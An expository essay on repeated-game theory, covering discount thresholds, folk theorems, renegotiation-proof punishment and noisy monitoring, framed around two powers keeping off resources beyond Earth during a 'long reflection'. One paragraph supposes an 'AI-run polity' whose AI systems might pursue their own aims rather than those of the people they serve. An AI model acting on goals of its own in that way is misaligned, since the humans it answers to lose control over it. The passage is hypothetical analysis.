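# Repeated games and mutual restraint among patient, long-lived powers

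## When does restraint enforce itself?

A repeated game models a situation in which the same parties face the same choice many times, and each can base its next move on what the others did before. Game theorists use such models to explain how parties keep promises that no court or police force can enforce. Two firms that dominate an industry may keep their prices high without a contract, and rival states may observe arms limits although nobody could arrest them for cheating. Such restraint is self-enforcing because each party expects that taking a gain today would provoke retaliation that leaves it worse off. The hardest cases involve powers, which are states or other actors so strong that no one above them can enforce their promises.

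One such case is the "long reflection", an idea promoted by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes it as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. He now treats it as one version of a broader idea, a society well placed to reach a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. In Ord's scheme, which the forum post *What is existential security* sets out, the reflection comes after humanity has permanently reduced the risk of its own destruction and before it sets about achieving its potential. Robin Hanson's critical post *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* quotes Ord as proposing that it last centuries and MacAskill as proposing perhaps a million years.

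Suppose two powers have agreed to leave the resources beyond Earth alone until the debate is over. Every year, each could send out machines to take some. The resources are worth having whatever the debate concludes, and a power that holds back while the other takes them ends up with less of everything, probably including influence over the outcome. If both take them, they waste much of the gain on racing each other and close off options they had meant to keep open.

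No world government exists to punish the taker, and it would be awkward to assume one for the long reflection. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* asks whether humanity could reach such a period. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection*, he objects that eliminating nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions, including some about global governance, and that the reflection was meant to settle those same decisions. Enforcement also leads to a regress, because an enforcer strong enough to hold two such powers to their word would be a third power, with nobody above it to enforce its own promise to step aside when the debate ends.

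The question is what two powers would do if left to themselves. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) asked this about "egoists", a term he applied even to those who care about others. A nation may care about its friends, or a sister about her brother, and still clash with them. Likewise, each of the two powers may want only a good future for everyone, but as long as they disagree about what that is, each has a reason to take from the other.

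### One round

Game theorists usually represent this conflict by the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two scientists at the RAND Corporation invented around 1950. Each player either cooperates or defects, which in this case means holding back or taking, and chooses without knowing the other's choice. With the payoffs that Axelrod used, power A's listed first, the outcomes are:

| | B holds back | B takes |
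|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A takes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a standard letter. R, the reward for mutual restraint, is 3, and P, the punishment when both powers take, is 1. If only one power takes, it gets T, which is 5, and the other gets S, the "sucker's payoff" of 0. The temptation, meaning how much more a power gets by violating than by complying, is therefore T − R, or 2 points.

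If B holds back, A gets 5 by taking and 3 by holding back. If B takes, A gets 1 by taking and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by taking whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both take and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Any payoffs ranked T > R > P > S (here 5, 3, 1 and 0) produce this result. The definition of a prisoner's dilemma also requires 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do better than mutual restraint by taking turns exploiting each other.

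Repetition matters in rivalries where both sides prefer mutual restraint to a free-for-all, but each would still rather take while the other holds back. In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Kenneth Oye warned political scientists to check the payoffs before trying to explain behaviour. If one side prefers a race to mutual restraint, the game is "Deadlock" and there is no common interest to protect. If neither side gains by taking while the other holds back, the game is "Harmony", and restraint needs no explanation. For example, a long peace over the resources beyond Earth might show only that nobody yet had a use for them.

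### Many rounds

Repetition alone is not enough to sustain restraint between the two powers. Suppose they know that the game will last exactly 100 years. In year 100 there is no future to protect, so both take. Both can foresee this in year 99, so restraint that year would gain them nothing, and they take then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. The argument fails if nobody knows which round is the last. Oye thought that states are normally in this position, because no experimenter ends their dealings after a set number of moves or at a set time.

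When the future is open-ended, whether restraint enforces itself depends on how much weight the powers give to later payoffs. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a power gives now to a payoff one period later. With a δ of 0.9, 10 points next year count as 9 today. The discount can come from impatience or from doubt that the next round will happen. A power that expects a one-in-ten chance each year of collapse, or of the relationship ending, has reason to value next year's payoff a tenth less even if it is perfectly patient.

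Now let both powers follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: hold back until the first violation, then take in every round for ever. A power that complies gets R in every round, and the discounted sum of that stream is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A power that violates gets T once and P ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the threshold:

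**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

With the payoffs in the table, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At that value, complying and violating are each worth 6 points. At δ = 0.6, complying is worth 7.5 and violating 6.5, and at δ = 0.4, complying is worth 5 and violating about 5.7. Because the rounds look alike, a power that has no reason to violate this year has none in any later year. The threat behind the rule is also believable, because once both sides have switched to taking, a side that returned to restraint on its own would get 0 instead of 1.

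Few would recommend grim trigger as a policy, but it is the harshest lasting punishment possible in this game, because a power can always secure at least P in each round by taking. If grim trigger cannot hold the two powers to permanent restraint, no other strategy can.

Milder rules require more patience. Under tit for tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. A power facing such a rival could take one year and hold back the next, alternating between payoffs of 5 and 0. This is profitable unless δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which here is 2/3. Forgiveness is still useful, especially when a power may mistake an innocent act for a violation.

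S does not appear in the grim-trigger threshold, because a would-be violator does not count its victim's loss. It matters to a power deciding whether to trust. Suppose A thinks that B may be following grim trigger, or may simply be about to take in every round. If A starts with restraint and has misjudged B, it loses 1 point in the first round (0 instead of 1) before it switches. If it has judged rightly, at δ = 0.6 it gains 1 point over violating at once, so restraint is the better bet only if A thinks B more likely than not to reciprocate. At δ = 0.9 the gain is 16 points, and a belief of about 6% is enough. Passing the threshold makes restraint possible. It does not make it certain, because two powers that each expect the other to take will both take, at any level of patience. (The *folk theorems*, general results on what patient players can sustain, leave this same gap.)

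### From rounds to years

How much patience a discount factor implies depends on how long a period lasts. If a power discounts at a yearly rate r and a period lasts Δ years, then δ = e^(−rΔ). The threshold of 0.5 therefore allows any rate up to ln 2/Δ, or about 0.69/Δ. With yearly periods, restraint can still enforce itself when the two powers discount the future at up to 69% a year. At that limit, they care half as much about next year as about this one. With ten-year periods, the limit is 6.9% a year.

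In the model, a violator receives T for one full period before anyone responds, so the period length Δ is the response lag, meaning the time from a violation until its punishment takes effect. With a ten-year period, a power could keep taking for ten years before the other noticed and responded.

The size of the temptation matters just as much. The next table gives the highest yearly discount rate at which restraint still pays, for three values of T, with R and P left at 3 and 1. (For the larger values S has to fall well below zero, or the powers would do better by taking turns. The threshold does not change.)

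| T | Threshold δ | Answer after 1 year | Answer after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 21 | 0.90 | 10.5% | 1.05% |
| 201 | 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.10% |

A power that discounts at 0.5% a year is ten times as patient as one that discounts at 5%, which is roughly in the range governments use to appraise public projects. In the top row, both powers keep the agreement whether the lag is one year or ten. In the middle row, both keep it with a one-year lag, but only the more patient power does with a ten-year lag. In the bottom row, only the more patient power keeps it with a one-year lag, and neither does with a ten-year lag. The tenfold difference in patience therefore changes the outcome in two of the six cases. It also matters little in the easy case when a power is unsure whether its rival will reciprocate. At 5% a year, with yearly periods and T = 5, a power does better by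 keeping the agreement if it thinks its rival is at least about 3% likely to reciprocate.

Ordinary patience is enough where temptations are modest and responses come quickly. Extra patience matters where responses are slow, where temptations are large, or where signals are poor, since a violation that may go unnoticed carries a smaller expected penalty for the same gain. The formula should use the effective discount rate, which adds to pure impatience the yearly chance that something ends the relationship or the power's stake in it. A ruler who discounts at 5%, sees a 20% yearly risk of losing office, and cares about nothing after that has an effective rate of about 25%. That ruler passes the one-year test in the top row but fails the ten-year one.

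### From egoists to states

Economists and mathematicians had worked on repeated games for decades before students of world politics began using them. Axelrod (1981), in *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*, offered international politics as one field of application among several, and his 1984 book brought the argument to a wide audience. Much of the book's fame came from two computer tournaments. Tit for tat, the simplest program entered in the first, beat 13 other entries and a random rule, then won again in a field of 62. The idea that lasted in international relations was a condition for stable cooperation that applies whatever strategy the players use. In a short essay adapted from the book, Axelrod wrote that cooperation is stable only if the future has "a sufficiently large shadow", meaning that the players must be likely enough to meet again and must care enough about those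 future meetings.

Axelrod's best-known illustration was the Western Front in the First World War, where small units faced each other across the same ground for long periods and often refrained from shooting to kill, against their own commanders' orders. Either side could have shelled the other's ration wagons, but it would then have lost its own. He applied the same reasoning to the superpowers. Once the United States and the Soviet Union knew that they would be dealing with each other indefinitely, he argued, the preconditions for cooperation would exist, and arms control could develop even without treaties. The Soviet Union dissolved seven years after *The Evolution of Cooperation* came out. This shows how badly even well-informed observers can misjudge the yearly chance that a relationship will end, though it does not refute the argument, which requires only that the end be unknown, not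 that it be distant.

"Shadow of the future" became a standard term in the field through a 1985 symposium in the journal *World Politics*. Oye's introduction named three features that favour cooperation without a government: the structure of the payoffs, the shadow of the future and the number of players. He cautioned that the model requires payoffs to stay roughly the same from round to round. That is fairly realistic for military budgets but not for surprise attacks, because a successful attack changes every later round. States may also disagree about what counts as a violation, as Washington and Moscow did over détente, or they may be unable to detect one or too divided at home to respond. In the closing essay, Axelrod and Robert Keohane added that international institutions can help by providing information about who has complied.

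All this work is about states run by people. An AI-run polity is a power in which AI systems make the main decisions, regardless of whose goals they serve. It might be a state whose officials have come to defer to AI systems, or a power whose AI systems pursue their own aims. The same threshold applies to it, because the formula depends only on a power's payoffs and discount factor. Whether restraint would be easier for an AI-run polity than for a human state depends on the size of those payoffs and that discount factor.

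Four variables determine those values. Patience sets r, and an AI-run polity might be more patient if it expected to last longer than governments do. Monitoring covers how reliably the other powers can tell a violation from innocent conduct and how soon they can respond. Axelrod thought speed was decisive for arms control, and that an agreement is stable only if the victim can detect cheating before it has accumulated too far for any response to work. Temptation is the gap between T and R, and a new technology can widen it faster than any change in patience could compensate. The last variable is the number of powers, which the two-player formula omits. Each additional power might violate the agreement or leave the burden of punishing violators to others.

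## What do the folk theorems prove, and what do they leave open?

The *folk theorems* extend the logic of grim trigger from one bargain in one game to almost every bargain that players might strike in almost every repeated game. They got their name because game theorists knew the basic result before anyone published it. In the versions below, every player sees exactly what the others did. Other versions allow for noisy signals.

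### Two theorems

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player would gain by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs. In a single round of the powers' game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to take. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved that players who discount the future little enough can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a one-round equilibrium would. They do this by agreeing that after any violation they will all play that one-round equilibrium for good. Grim trigger is this plan applied to the prisoner's dilemma.

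The better outcome has to be feasible, which means the powers could reach it on average through some mixture of the results in the payoff table. If both powers held back in half of all years and only A took in the other half, A would average 4 and B 1.5, so that pair of payoffs is feasible. No mixture gives both powers an average of 5.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, asked what players could sustain with harsher threats. The harshest lasting threat against a player is to hold it to its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it makes its best reply to whatever they do. For the two powers the minmax is 1, because either can guarantee itself at least that much by taking every year. No player would accept an average below its minmax, since it can secure its minmax alone. Fudenberg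 and Maskin proved that in any two-player game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each of them more than its minmax. A bargain must obviously be feasible and leave no player below its minmax, but Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, found it surprising that hardly anything else is required.

In the original game the two theorems cover the same bargains, because the minmax and the one-round equilibrium both give 1. They differ once the powers can hurt each other at a cost to themselves. Suppose that each can also blockade the other. A power that blockades gets −2 whatever its rival does, and the rival gets 0 at best:

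| | B holds back | B takes | B blockades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, −2 |
| A takes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| A blockades | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Nobody would blockade in a single round, since taking always gives a higher payoff. In the one-round equilibrium, both sides still take and get 1 each, but the minmax payoff has fallen to 0.

### Why punishers need a reward

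B could threaten to blockade A for ever if A violates. The threat would strongly deter A if A believed it, but B would get −2 a year for carrying it out, when it could always get at least 0 by taking. Game theorists therefore look for a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which every player does best by sticking to its strategy at every point the game could reach, including after a violation. The permanent blockade fails this test, but Friedman's plan passes because each side's best reply to a rival that takes is to take.

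An obvious repair is to punish any power that fails to punish, then any power that fails to punish that failure, and so on. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, showed that this works when players do not discount the future. With discounting it can fail, as Fudenberg and Maskin showed with an example in which punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim. The same is true of the blockade. Compared with restraint, the blockading power loses 5 points a year (−2 instead of 3) and its target loses only 3 (0 instead of 3). B would therefore blockade A only under threat of something worse than A's own punishment, and whoever had to carry out that threat would need to face a still worse one. Punishments can be made worse only by making them longer, and beyond some point the extra years are too far off to matter.

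Fudenberg and Maskin got around this by making both sides suffer together and then rewarding both for seeing it through. For the two powers, the plan runs as follows:

1. Both hold back every year.
2. If either violates, both blockade for a fixed number of years and then return to restraint.
3. If either fails to blockade when it should, the count of blockade years starts again.

A power that skips a blockade year gets at most 0 that year because its rival is blockading, and it also delays the return to 3 a year. The blockade must last long enough to cancel the gain from violating, but not so long that the return to restraint is not worth waiting for. The core of the proof is that some length meets both conditions whenever the players are patient enough.

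In this game, one year of blockade is enough to sustain restraint at a discount factor of only 0.4. At that value, a year of blockade followed by permanent restraint is worth −2 + (0.4 × 3)/0.6, or 0. Skipping the blockade brings 0 now and the same punishment next year, also worth 0, so a power gains nothing by skipping it. Violating restraint brings 5 now and then the punishment, for a total of 5. Complying is worth 3/0.6, also 5, so restraint just holds. Grim trigger needs a δ of 0.5. The new threshold comes from the old formula with the minmax in place of P, or (5 − 3)/(5 − 0). No plan can lower it further, because a power can always secure 0 by taking.

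With a one-year response lag, the highest annual discount rate compatible with restraint rises from 69% to 92%. With the larger temptation of T = 21, it rises from 10.5% to about 15%. These increases are useful but small compared with the effect of responding faster, since responding ten times sooner raises the limit tenfold.

With three or more players, there may be no single set of actions that holds all of them to their minmax at once. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, the others hold the violator to its minmax for a while, then settle into a new arrangement that gives each punisher a small bonus. A player that fails to do its part in the punishment loses the bonus and becomes the next target. This works only if the players can reward one player without rewarding all of them equally. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players always receive identical payoffs. Their minmax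 is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them an average payoff below 1/4, because nobody can punish one player without punishing everyone. Rival powers seldom have interests this closely aligned.

### One punishment for every offence

Both theorems show that some δ below 1 is high enough to sustain a bargain, but neither gives the exact patience required. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) provides a way to find it. Any deviation by a player is punished with the subgame-perfect equilibrium that is worst for that player. If these punishments cannot enforce a bargain, no others can. This result covers strategies without randomising. With two powers, an analyst therefore needs to specify only three paths instead of searching through every possible threat: what both do if all goes well, what happens if A violates, and what happens if B does.

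Abreu called such a set of punishments an optimal penal code. At a δ of 0.4, the one-year blockade is an example, since it pushes the violator's payoff down to the minmax. Optimal punishments often have this pattern of a harsh spell followed by a return to good terms. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) found that a "stick and carrot" code always suffices in a large class of games where circumstances change over time and players can pay one another.

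In an optimal code the punishment does not depend on the size of the offence, so a small theft, a large one and a failure to join a blockade all bring the same worst-case punishment. This severity does no harm in the model, because nobody commits an offence and the punishment never happens. It would harm real powers that sometimes misread each other, because they would sometimes trigger the punishment by mistake.

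### Too many equilibria

Rasmusen (1992) briefly defined the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. This seriously limits its use for predicting what two powers will do. For example, taking from each other forever remains an equilibrium, however patient the powers are.

Very unequal bargains are equilibria too. Suppose a public lottery each year gives A a 60% chance to take while B holds back, and that otherwise both hold back. A averages 4.2 and B only 1.2. B still does slightly better than in a free-for-all, so the threat of one deters it from breaking the bargain, provided that δ is at least 0.91 (a yearly rate of about 9.5% or less). Two powers that discount at 20% could sustain equal restraint but not this bargain. Greater patience thus makes more bad bargains enforceable along with the good ones. If blockades are also possible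 and both powers are patient enough, A could take in nine years out of ten and leave B an average of 0.3. This is less than B would get if both took, but B would accept it because the punishment for breaking the bargain would now hold it near 0.

Some equilibria also defeat the purpose of the agreement, which is to leave the resources alone until a debate is over. At a δ of 0.25, far too low for permanent restraint, the powers could still take turns, with A taking in odd years and B in even ones. Each would alternate between 5 and 0, which is at least as good as getting 1 every year. But one of them would be taking resources every year.

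Theorists have tried to narrow the field by asking which equilibrium is the safer bet. This turns A's gamble on B's intentions into a general rule, on the assumption that A thinks B equally likely to follow grim trigger or to take in every round. Holding back in the first round costs A the difference P − S if B takes. If B reciprocates, it gains A

R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ).

At even odds, restraint is the better bet when this gain is at least as large as P − S. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

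**δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).**

In the running example, this threshold is (5 + 1 − 3 − 0)/5, or 0.6, compared with the 0.5 needed for restraint to be possible at all. With a one-year lag, the highest yearly discount rate allowed falls from 69% at the 0.5 threshold to 51% at 0.6.

Unlike the earlier threshold, the stricter one depends on the sucker's payoff S, which a power gets when it holds back while its rival takes. If S is −5 instead of 0, the earlier threshold stays at 0.5 but the stricter one rises to 0.8. An agreement that leaves the honest party badly exposed in the first round may therefore fail even between powers patient enough to keep it. Defences that limit the damage from a first violation would help, even if they didn't reduce the temptation to violate.

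*Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels) derives the stricter threshold from axioms. In experiments where the two thresholds gave different predictions, the stricter one had strong predictive power. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser 2013) finds that above this threshold there is an equilibrium that survives small errors in what players observe and small changes in their payoffs. *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo 2015) adds that the less risky cooperation is, the more forgiving the parties can be when one of them needs punishing.

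Even odds are the conventional assumption for a player who knows nothing about its partner, but two powers that have negotiated a treaty have some information about each other. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, generalised the threshold to any belief p that the partner will reciprocate. With the payoffs used here, the threshold is (1 + p)/(1 + 3p). It is 0.71 for a power that puts the chance of reciprocation at a quarter, and 0.51 at p = 0.9, which Andres thought realistic for players who can talk first. Talking therefore removes most of the gap between the two thresholds, but some of the gap remains as long as there is any doubt.

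### When both sides would rather forgive

Talking can also undermine the threat of punishment. If two powers can meet before the game and choose a good equilibrium, they can meet again after a violation. Under grim trigger, each would then get 1 a year for ever, but each could get 3 a year by starting afresh, so even the victim gains by proposing that they overlook the violation. If A foresees this, it can take 5 this year and go back to 3 next year, so the threat no longer deters it. The blockade plan has the same weakness, because both sides would rather skip the year at −2.

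Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, saw an inconsistency in the standard account, which holds that the parties can sustain cooperation but assumes they would abandon it after one violation, even though the game itself has not changed. They proposed that a plan should also be "weakly renegotiation-proof", meaning that it never leads to a situation that both players like less than another situation the same plan allows. Grim trigger, under which one violation ends cooperation permanently, fails this test because both players prefer its cooperative phase to its punishment phase.

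Their solution is a punishment that benefits the victim. After A violates, A must hold back for a set period while B takes. B gets 5 a year during the punishment instead of 3, so it has no reason to end it early. A gets 0 a year, and accepts this because refusing would bring it only 1 that year and restart the punishment.

A one-year penance deters violations if δ is at least 2/3, because A gains 2 points by violating and loses 3 the year after. A two-year penance deters more strongly, but A must be patient enough to complete it. Two years at 0 followed by restraint must be worth at least as much to A as 1 point a year for ever, which requires 3δ² ≥ 1, or a δ of at least about 0.58. This is the binding condition, so the two-year plan works for any δ above it. Protection against renegotiation therefore requires only slightly more patience from these powers than grim trigger, which needs a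 δ of 0.5.

van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved the general point for this game. Sufficiently patient players can sustain every outcome that the folk theorem allows with punishments that the punisher always profits from carrying out. Renegotiation therefore does nothing to rule out the unequal bargains either.

In other games, fewer agreements can be sustained. Farrell and Maskin studied two firms that want to share the highest joint profit. If the firms compete by choosing quantities, each must receive more than a ninth of the profit, or no renegotiation-proof punishment can hold them to the deal. If they compete on price, each needs nearly a third. In a variant of stone-scissors-paper, the parties can sustain nothing better than the one-round equilibrium. The result depends on whether the innocent side can keep the violator's payoff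 low without lowering its own. Economic sanctions and blockades usually hurt both parties. Letting the victim take part of what the violator wanted comes closer to what the theory requires, but it also uses up some of the resources the agreement was meant to protect.

Theorists disagree about how strict the test for renegotiation-proofness should be. Both sides may prefer another credible plan to one that is weakly renegotiation-proof. Farrell and Maskin defined a stronger test to exclude such cases, but found that in some games no plan passes it. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a later paper that models the renegotiation itself, describes a satisfactory treatment of the problem as a longstanding challenge.

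### Known end dates

The agreement set to last exactly 100 years unravelled because its last year had only one equilibrium, mutual taking. If the last years had both a good and a bad self-enforcing outcome, the powers could use the threat of the bad one to deter taking right up to those years.

Suppose, for instance, that each power can also guard a share of the resources. If both guard, each gets 2, and neither gains by switching alone. Mutual taking, which gives each 1, is still an equilibrium too. The powers can then agree to hold back for the first 97 of 100 years and guard for the last three. If either violates the agreement, both take until the end. Without discounting, a power that violates in year 97 gets 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 points from then on, while one that complies gets 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9. A power that violates earlier loses more. Restraint therefore holds for all 97 years, and each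 power averages 2.97 points a year over the century.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for games with a known end. If the game is long enough and meets weak conditions, which the plain prisoner's dilemma does not, players can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above the minmax.

Renegotiation could undermine this solution too. After a violation, both powers would still prefer to guard in the closing years, and if they can agree to do so, the threat of punishment disappears. In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1993) found that as the game gets longer, the outcomes that survive renegotiation either shrink to a single point or form a connected range of efficient outcomes. The arrangement in the guarding example would better withstand renegotiation if there were two possible final settlements, one more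 favourable to A and the other to B. If A committed a violation, the powers would adopt the settlement that favoured B, and B would have no reason to waive the punishment.

Doubt about the other side's motives can also sustain restraint, even when the last year has only one equilibrium. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson developed this explanation in the early 1980s, and Fudenberg and Maskin turned it into a general theorem. Suppose each power thinks there is a 10% chance that the other stubbornly follows grim trigger, holding back to the very end unless provoked. An ordinary, calculating power then has a reason to behave like a stubborn one, because taking would reveal what it is and set off mutual taking for the rest of the game.

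Fudenberg and Maskin's argument gives a figure for how long restraint lasts. With n years left, a power that violates gets at most 5 + (n − 1) points. If it holds back until its rival violates, it gets 3n if the rival is stubborn, and otherwise, at worst, 0 this year and 1 in each later year. With a 10% chance of stubbornness, holding back is better whenever at least 25 years remain, so the argument secures restraint for the first 76 years of a 100-year agreement. With a 1% chance, at least 250 years must remain, so the argument doesn't secure restraint in a 100-year agreement, but it does for the first three-quarters of a 1,000-year one.

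The weakness of this explanation is that it depends on what kind of stubbornness the powers suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that, in two-player games, an equally small chance that a player has some other quirk can support any bargain the folk theorem allows. If B suspected that A might be a power that insists on taking three years in five and retaliates when refused, A could exploit that suspicion to get three years in five.

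## How accurate must monitoring be?

The folk theorems above assume perfect monitoring, but real powers have to infer one another's conduct from signals that can mislead. Analysts may mistake a scientific probe for a mining ship, or miss a mining ship. The powers will then sometimes punish innocent conduct and sometimes let a violation pass.

### Punishing the innocent

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel whose members agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output but not its rivals'. All the firms see the market price, which falls if someone overproduces but also if demand is weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

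No firm cheats in this equilibrium. Each can work out that the others have no reason to, so when the price falls, they all know that weak demand caused it. They start the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it. Once a firm expects the others to compete, it gains nothing by limiting its own output alone.

In this model, such price wars hold the cartel together, although economists had usually taken them as signs that a cartel was failing. Green and Porter thought the model fitted American rail freight in the 1880s well. In an example with numbers close to Porter's estimates for that industry, a false alarm occurs in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore start a price war about once a year and spend a fifth of their time in one.

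If α is the chance of a false alarm in a normal period and a punishment lasts L periods, the share of time the parties spend cooperating is 1/(1 + αL). With a 1% false-alarm rate and ten-period punishments, this is about 91%. The parties spend the other 9% in punishment although nobody has done anything wrong. The two powers' average yearly payoff falls from 3 to about 2.82.

That is a modest price, but the scheme also has to deter. Let β be the chance of an alarm in a year when one power violates, and suppose that both powers take throughout the punishment. Call D the amount by which being on good terms is worth more than taking for ever. Restraint adds 2 points a year, and an alarm wipes out a share 1 − δ^L of D, so

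D = 2/[1 − δ + δα(1 − δ^L)].

A violation gains 2 points at once and raises the chance of losing that share of D by β − α. It does not pay if δ(β − α)(1 − δ^L)D is at least 2, which simplifies to

**β ≥ 2α + (1 − δ)/[δ(1 − δ^L)].**

With a 1% false-alarm rate and ten-year punishments, a violation must raise the alarm at least 15% of the time if the powers discount at 5% a year, and 12% of the time if they discount at 0.1%. Permanent punishment lowers these figures to about 7.1% and 2.1%, but then a false alarm ends restraint for good after 100 years on average. With the payoffs in this example, a violation has to more than double the alarm rate however patient the powers are. False alarms reduce the benefits of restraint, and those benefits are all that a violator stands to lose.

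### Telling the parties apart

The firms in Green and Porter's model sell identical goods at one price, so they can't tell who overproduced or punish a suspect alone, and must punish everyone. Two powers may be better able to identify a violator, since each could watch the other's launch sites.

In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for noisy public signals, which all players see. If the signals make each player's violations statistically detectable and allow the players to distinguish one player's violation from another's, sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than a one-round equilibrium would. Under further conditions, each player's payoff need only exceed the minmax payoff. *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) contrasts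 price wars, which deter violations by destroying value for everyone, with Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's method, which transfers future payoffs from the suspect to the other players.

Suppose each power has its own alarm, which goes off in 1% of years if it complies and 2% if it violates. Under the shared punishment, these rates are too close to sustain restraint at any level of patience. Now suppose each alarm about A instead moves 200 points of future payoff from A to B, for example by giving B a larger share of later turns at taking. A violation makes this transfer one percentage point more likely, so it lowers A's future payoff by an average of 2 points, which equals the gain from violating (ignoring one year's discounting). Both powers have false alarms equally often, so the transfers roughly cancel over time, and very patient powers lose almost nothing.

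The difficulty is the size of the transfer. Discounted at 5% a year, even a payoff of 5 points every year forever is worth only about 103 points today, so A does not have 200 points to lose. Discounted at 0.1% a year, 3 points every year forever are worth about 3,000 today, which is enough to cover a loss of 200.

These calculations also assume that the alarm rates are known, but nobody would have the records to estimate them for a new kind of agreement. In *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010) found conditions under which a folk theorem still holds when players are unsure of both the payoffs and how signals depend on conduct.

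### How much a noisy signal can deter

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin took the quality of the signals as fixed and let patience rise without limit. A power with a given discount rate needs to know whether its signals are good enough already. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that in any Nash equilibrium

**gain from a violation ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].**

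The gain is the temptation averaged over everything that happens in the game, with early periods weighted more heavily. The term δ/(1 − δ) measures patience. It is about 19.5 for a power that discounts at 5% a year and about 1,000 for one that discounts at 0.1%.

Detectability measures how much a violation changes the probabilities of the signals. It is calculated by squaring the change in each signal's probability, dividing by that signal's probability under compliance, and summing over all possible signals. Statisticians call this sum the χ²-divergence. The division gives extra weight to signals that compliance rarely produces.

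Payoff variance is the variation in a power's own payoff over the course of the game. A power that gets 3 half the time and 1 the other half has a variance of 1. If both powers held back every year, the variance would be 0 and the bound would allow no temptation. Noisy monitoring therefore cannot sustain unbroken restraint. Green and Porter's price wars are one source of the variation in payoffs, and every other scheme needs a source too.

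A violation is deterred only if it lowers the power's expected future payoff. The fall is small if the signals hardly depend on conduct or if future payoffs hardly depend on the signals. More exactly, it cannot exceed the square root of the product of detectability and the variance of future payoffs. That variance must come from differences in what the power receives in later periods, and discounting shrinks those differences more the further off they are. The proof adds up these limits across the whole game to get the bound.

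If the gain and the payoff variance are both 1, the bound requires a detectability of at least (1 − δ)/δ. Suppose an alarm goes off in 1% of years under compliance and 2% under violation. The alarm contributes 0.01²/0.01, or 0.01, and its absence contributes 0.01²/0.99, or about 0.0001, for a total detectability of about 0.010. For a power that discounts at 5% a year, the required detectability is about 0.051, so no plan could deter it with this alarm. At 0.1% a year, the requirement falls to about 0.001, roughly a tenth of what the alarm provides.

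Small changes in the alarm rates move the dividing line a long way:

| Alarm rate if complying | Alarm rate if violating | Detectability | Highest yearly discount rate the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.0011 | 0.11% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.16 | 15% |

In the top three rows, a violation adds one percentage point to the alarm rate, but that increase matters far more when false alarms are rare. Players with ordinary patience pass the test once a violation raises the alarm 5% of the time instead of 2%, even though such a detector is still very poor.

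Because of the square root, a temptation twice as large requires four times the detectability or about four times the patience, if the payoff variance stays the same. Earlier bounds were looser because they came from examining one moment at a time, as the 200-point calculation does. A plan can make much of the future depend on a single year's signal, but then less can depend on the signals of other years. Sugaya and Wolitzky accounted for this by averaging over the whole relationship.

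The bound also holds however the powers share their information. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that it holds even if a neutral mediator receives every signal that any player would have seen and privately tells each player what to do. A joint inspectorate would therefore have to produce better evidence, and not just pool the existing evidence, to get past the bound. However, the result assumes that any signal that can follow a violation can also occur under compliance, so no signal ever proves a violation. As signals approach proof, detectability grows without limit and the constraint disappears.

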